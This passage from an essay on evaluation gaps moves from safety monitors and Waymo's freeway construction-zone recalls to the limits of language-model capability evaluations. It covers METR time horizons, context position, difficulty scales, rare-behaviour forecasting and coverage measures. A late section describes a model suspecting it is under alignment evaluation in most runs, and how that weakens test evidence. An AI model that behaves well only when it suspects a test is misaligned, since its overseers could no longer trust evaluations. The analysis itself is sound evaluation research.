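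A fallback can even make a good policy more dangerous. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 runs. A monitor catches 90 percent of these failures but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, and the fallback fails once in every 100 times it takes over. The failures per 10,000 runs are then

- 0.1 that the monitor misses;
- about 0.01 that it catches but the fallback cannot prevent;
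- about 5 that the fallback causes after false alarms.

The total is about 5.1, five times as many as without the monitor. The monitor would lower the total only if the fallback failed less than about once in 560 interventions. An evaluator therefore has to test the fallback as thoroughly as the policy, with tests that start at the moments when the monitor hands over control.

Supporters reply that the fallback can be much simpler than the policy, which makes it easier to prove safe. This argument is convincing for a machine with an obvious safe action, such as a robot arm that can stop. It is less convincing for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, or for a car on a freeway, where stopping in a lane creates a new hazard.

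### Waymo and the freeway closures

Waymo's record shows how restriction works in practice. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

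During the same period, the cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second failure supports the critics' objection, because a response meant to keep the car safe put it in a different danger.

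Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Passenger rides returned gradually from late July. The failures then recurred, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In another incident that month, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

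On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (quoted in KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software fix, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

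The low crash rate and the ban are compatible, partly because an average can hide a bad region, but also because the crash rate reflects whether the car injures anyone, while the regulator's decision rests on whether it stays out of closed lanes. Nobody was hurt in the incidents, so they would not have raised the injury-crash rate even if the company had reported it for construction zones alone. The data behind the 82 percent figure also end in June, before the autumn incidents, and Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that the software has changed since many of those miles were driven.

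Construction zones were also a listed dimension, at least after April. Waymo knew about the condition, changed the software and declared the problem fixed. It is unclear whether the update helped, because judging that from the number of incidents requires knowing how many closures the cars met. The incidents were also not independent. All 13 of the earlier cases happened on three days, when several cars with the same software met the same kind of closure. One untested condition can therefore cause many failures at once in a fleet that runs the same policy.

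Excluding every freeway is a crude way to avoid closed lanes, since most freeway driving involves none, but Waymo could not exclude only the closures because its cars did not recognise them reliably. A restriction has to be based on something the operator can determine reliably, and a map shows which roads are freeways. The flood restriction likewise excluded places and weather in which floods were likely. Excluding freeways reduces service and also moves trips onto city streets, which have their own dangers.

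Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over while the company gathers evidence. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Under the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure to show that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets. Twenty cars that pass the same row of cones on the same night would count as little more than one independent encounter.

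## Whether capability evaluations of general models have the same gap

An engineer can at least list operating conditions such as lane closures and airspeeds. This is harder for a general-purpose language model, which takes in text and is used for work as different as debugging a server and summarising a will. Evaluators test such a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. Developers, customers and governments then use the score to judge how the model will perform on tasks that nobody tested.

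One argument that capability evaluations have the same gap is that a benchmark is a finite sample from an enormous space. When people say that a model "can program" because it passed 90 percent of 500 programming problems, they are making an inference about all the other problems. The three kinds of untested condition also have counterparts here. A new task may closely resemble ones the model passed, be longer than any task in the benchmark, or differ in something the benchmark held fixed, such as whether the instructions contain a mistake. The networks are related too, since vision-language-action models are built on large pretrained models, and some of their near-perfect scores fell sharply when a camera was moved.

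The argument against the comparison is that text has no agreed measure of distance and no outer limits. A speed of 10 metres per second lies between 9 and 11, but there is no agreed halfway point between a geography quiz and a request to fix a memory leak. Adding the word "not" to a question can also reverse the right answer. On this view, a benchmark score supports a statistical claim about the population its tasks came from, and the gaps between those tasks are only a metaphor.

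This objection is convincing for the space of all text, but less so for particular properties of a task. Tasks vary in length, difficulty and the amount of material to read, and testers can vary how much computing they allow. Each of these axes has intermediate values, and researchers have measured what happens at them.

### One success or no failures

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim that it is safe holds only if it never fails. Suppose a model does something in one of every 500 tasks of some kind. A tester who tries 100 of them has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. If the behavior is finding a serious flaw in a bank's software, a tester who misses it underestimates the model's ability. If it is deleting a customer's files without permission, the tester overestimates the model's safety. Missing a dangerous ability means both underestimating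 what the model can do and overestimating how safe it is.

Capability evaluators therefore have a reason to search for successes, just as falsification searches for failures. They try different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, because a repeatable success shows that the model has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. One success is not enough to support many practical claims, however. A company that wants to hand a job over to a model needs to know how often the model completes it.

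### Task length and the fitted curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurement along one axis. It gives models about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it. For each model, METR (2026) fits a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, the probability of success on a task of length t is

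p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run by itself.

In March 2026, the longest horizon was that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures put its 80 percent horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. METR also fitted the curve to altered data in which the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to just over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.95. The two curves give these predictions:

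| Task length | Actual results | With every task under 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 160 hours | 17% | 6% |

At four hours, well within the range of the data, the curves almost agree. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows are extrapolations, and at 160 hours one prediction is nearly three times the other. The entire difference comes from a few failures on very short tasks. The curve's formula gives such failures almost no probability, so when a model does fail a very short task, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere, including at untested lengths.

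The first curve can also be read at a higher standard of reliability. Its 99 percent horizon is

12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.6) ≈ 20 seconds.

Nobody should take that number literally either, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon implies little about reliability. METR explains in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

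### Where the long tasks run out

Uncertainty grows quickly as a model nears the limit of the task set. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that evaluators need tasks on both sides of a model's limit to locate it. Opus 4.6 had begun to solve the hardest tasks. It completed 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

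The choice of tasks affects the result more than the choice of curve. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, five research tasks on which the model did unusually well. METR found no sign that it had memorised them. An aircraft tester would face the same problem if five flights determined the result for the top half of the speed range.

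The task lengths are also uncertain, a problem with no real parallel for airspeed. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest (METR, 2026). According to its later analysis, one in five estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

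ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals widened by only 14 percent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time was much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every variation. An evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that horizons are growing quickly without knowing how long any one of them is.

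Equal steps along the axis aren't equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the assumed relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten.

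METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They come from a set with much longer tasks, which extends the range of the data. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times are still estimates, so task length remains least certain in the range the newest models have reached.

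### Tasks of the same length

Tasks of equal length can have very different outcomes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate near 50 percent therefore came largely from combining tasks it always passed with tasks it always failed. The length of a new two-hour task alone would not show which group it belonged to.

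OpenAI's records of its own research work show the same pattern on a larger scale. In October 2026, its agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and 35 percent of those estimated to take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A curve of the form METR uses, drawn through the midpoints of the two length bands, would reach 50 percent success at about 2.4 hours and 80 percent at about 17 minutes.

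Estimates of how long a task the best models can do include both a work week and 2.4 hours. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the model succeeded, while work inside a company depends on context and on what colleagues will accept. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation with company records. Both measurements could be right, since they cover different task populations, but the disagreement shows that length is only one of several ways tasks differ, and that the others can matter more.

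METR's November update tried to cover some of those others. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them judged none useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Such tasks are few and slow to score, so it is hard to fit a curve to them.

### Context, position and budget

A model's context is the text it can process at once. Its length and the position of an important passage within it are both numeric variables. Testers often hide one sentence in a long document and ask the model about it, repeating the test over a grid of lengths and positions.

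One early experiment found something close to an interpolation failure. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered correctly 75.8 percent of the time when that document came first and 63.2 percent when it came last. When it came tenth, accuracy was 53.8 percent, slightly below the 56.1 percent the model scored with no documents. A tester who had tested only the first and last positions and interpolated linearly would have predicted about 70 percent. Newer models find single passages far more reliably, so these figures are out of date, but the experiment shows that accuracy on a text task can dip between two points where it is higher.

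Few axes of an aircraft's envelope guarantee that a score between two tested points lies between the scores at those points, but inference budget, the computing that a tester allows per task, can. Suppose a model may try a task several times and a program recognises any correct answer. Extra attempts can't undo a success, so the share of tasks solved at least once never falls as the number of attempts rises. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that an open model solved 15.9 percent of a set of software problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. Its score with 50 attempts therefore had to lie between those two figures.

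The guarantee doesn't extend past the largest budget tested, and it fails if nobody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. It also covers only abilities. If each attempt has some chance of causing harm, more attempts make harm more likely, so a safety test with one attempt per task is weak evidence of the risk from a user who makes 250.

### Difficulty

If models failed only on hard tasks, a tester could find the difficulty at which failures begin and trust the model on anything easier. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a threshold in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested three families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, and rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. For addition, difficulty rose with the number of carried digits.

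Models made more errors on harder questions, as people would expect, but they made some at every level of difficulty. Later models in each family solved many more hard questions but were still not fully reliable on easy ones. They also declined to answer less often, and some of the earlier refusals became wrong answers. These models are several generations old, and current ones make far fewer such mistakes. The problem still affects METR's fits, because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes.

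One explanation is that a single scale of difficulty mixes too many things. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge it requires. A language model assigns the ratings using written definitions of the levels, which run from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like a time horizon.

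A simple statistical model trained on these ratings predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether GPT-4o and another large model would answer a given question correctly. That figure needs a baseline, because always guessing "correct" for a model that passes 80 percent of questions is right 80 percent of the time. Tests on a benchmark left out of training are more informative, and there the ratings held up better than predictors based on the wording of the questions.

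Rating questions on 18 scales is the best answer so far to the complaint that text has no measure of distance. Two questions with the same ratings are close in a way that helps predict results, however different their wording. But the scales also bring back the problem of dimensions, because six levels on each give 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴, combinations, and the 16,000 questions can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A prediction that is right 88 percent of the time gives a useful average but doesn't identify which of the remaining 12 percent are dangerous.

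### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and then users send billions. If none of 1,000 test queries produces a given behaviour, that supports only the claim that fewer than about 0.3 percent of queries do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each came to producing the behaviour.

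Every query has some probability p of leading to the unwanted behaviour, even if it is one in a million. If the behaviour is producing a fixed piece of text, testers can calculate p from the probabilities that the model computes for each successive word. For broader behaviours, they have to estimate p by sampling many answers. Like a margin in aircraft testing, p measures how close a test is to failure.

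The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the highest scores then follow a straight line,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Testers fit a and b to the most dangerous queries in their sample and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

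Suppose one query in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with a probability above 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in queries then divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 at 100 queries to 4, 2.67, 1.78 and finally 1.19 at a million. The forecast is that the most dangerous of a million queries will produce the behaviour about 6.5 percent of the time (10^−1.19), although a tester who ran only the first 1,000 would almost certainly not have seen it.

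A small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further it extrapolates. If the exponent really shrank by a factor of 1.3 each time instead of 1.5, the same calculation would give 1.5 percent. The experiments extrapolated to up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had sampled, and most predictions of the worst query's probability came within a factor of ten of the measured value. At that accuracy, a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. Developers can use such forecasts as a warning that a problem is coming, but not to certify that none is.

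The line also describes only the population that the sample came from. If users find a way of asking that no test query resembles, or attackers search for one, the tail of the old sample contains no information about it. Statistical testing of aircraft has the same weakness, although atmospheric conditions aren't chosen to make the policy fail.

### Importing coverage

Software testers have begun to build coverage measures for language models from written rules, which avoids having to divide up the space of text. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) do this in *Skill Coverage* for agent skills, which are documents that instruct an AI agent in a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. They turn each document into a list of testable instructions, each with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent must use Excel formulas.

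A run covers an instruction if its condition arises. The run then passes or fails that instruction, and either result counts as covered:

skill coverage = (instruction–run pairs labelled pass or fail) / (all instruction–run pairs).

The run covers the rule on formulas only if the agent adds a calculated value. If the agent works out the values in Python and pastes them in, the run covers the rule and the agent fails it.

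Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 skill documents, from which they extracted 4,283 instructions. Across five combinations of agent and model, runs covered an average of 38.66 to 45.51 percent of the instructions that applied to their tasks. The combinations with the best success rates did not have the highest coverage. Even successful runs covered only 50 to 61 percent, so a passed task leaves much of the skill untested.

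These figures are averages over single runs, which makes the benchmark look less thorough than it is. An instruction covered in only one of three runs counts as a third covered, even though it has been tested. The coverage labels, which a language model assigned, are also imperfect. They matched human labels in 88.58 percent of 359 sampled cases, while two people agreed with each other in 98.05 percent. Differences of a few points between agents are therefore hard to interpret, but the finding that many instructions go untested still holds.

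The researchers also rewrote the skill documents to emphasise the rules the agents had broken, then ran the failed tasks again. On average, 16 percent of the attempts succeeded. Agents vary from run to run, so some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes, and the 16 percent figure doesn't exclude them.

In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) generate safety tests from the text of AI companies' usage policies and Chinese regulations. They split the text into separate prohibitions and report 100 percent policy clause coverage, meaning that every prohibition has at least one test. Like per-axis coverage of an envelope, this shows only that testers haven't forgotten a rule.

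Their second measure does use distance. A separate network converts every question to a list of numbers, and a question in an existing benchmark counts as covered if some generated question lies within a chosen distance of it. Unusual questions get more weight. Suppose a benchmark has 90 near-identical questions weighted 0.05 each and 10 unusual questions weighted 0.45 each. Covering only the near-identical questions then scores 50 percent, where a plain count would give 90 percent.

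The choice of distance decides the result:

| Benchmark | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96.12% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 45.15% | 73.91% | 93.21% |
| AirBench | 29.24% | 68.38% | 94.80% |
| SOS-Bench | 8.90% | 54.20% | 94.87% |

The same questions cover either a tenth of SOS-Bench or nearly all of it, depending on the distance chosen. For an aircraft, an engineer could choose the distance by asking how far from a tested speed a pass still holds. Lu and colleagues give no such reason for preferring 0.4 or 0.6, as critics of the analogy would expect.

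### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft's controller, a language model can often detect from its input whether it is being tested, since the text may contain an oddly convenient password or a company that doesn't exist. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

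The figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but it does weaken the evidence from good behaviour. Suspicion of a test is a condition that has the same value in nearly every run, like the absence of ice in a simulator that doesn't model ice. Out of 1,000 runs without a failure, about 40 would show no sign of suspicion. If only those 40 resemble ordinary use, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to 7.5 percent.

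A camera policy can also react to the difference between simulated and real images, but unlike a model that has learned what evaluators want, it has no reason to perform better when tested. More tests of the same kind can't help with this problem, however well they cover every other axis. Realistic tests built from records of actual use might help. Evidence that the model also says it suspects a test during actual use would help too, since that condition would then be the same in tests and in use.

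### What would settle it

Whether the analogy holds is partly an empirical question, and the answer can differ between axes. For task length, evaluators can test it by predicting held-out data. METR has started doing this, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The best predictions came from a curve with one slope shared by all models, which suggests that the separate slopes partly reflected noise. A harder test would fit the curve only to tasks under four hours, predict success on the longer ones, and repeat this for each generation of models.

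The small-step test suggested for robot policies would also work for general models. Testers could move a key passage through a document a page at a time, or add files to a programming problem one by one. If models that pass at both ends of the range regularly fail somewhere in between, their evaluations have the same gap as tests of robot policies.

For text without an obvious axis, an evaluator can test a proposed distance by checking whether it predicts when two questions will have the same outcome. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of its questions. Two unrelated questions will have the same outcome 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If pairs within a distance of 0.1 agree 95 percent of the time, and agreement falls towards 68 percent as the distance grows, then a pass on one question is evidence about nearby questions, and the evaluator can see how far that evidence extends.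 If agreement stays near 68 percent at every distance, the measure gives no useful sense in which one question lies between others, and coverage scores based on it are uninformative. Lu and colleagues' three thresholds could be compared in this way, as could ADeLe's 18 scales.
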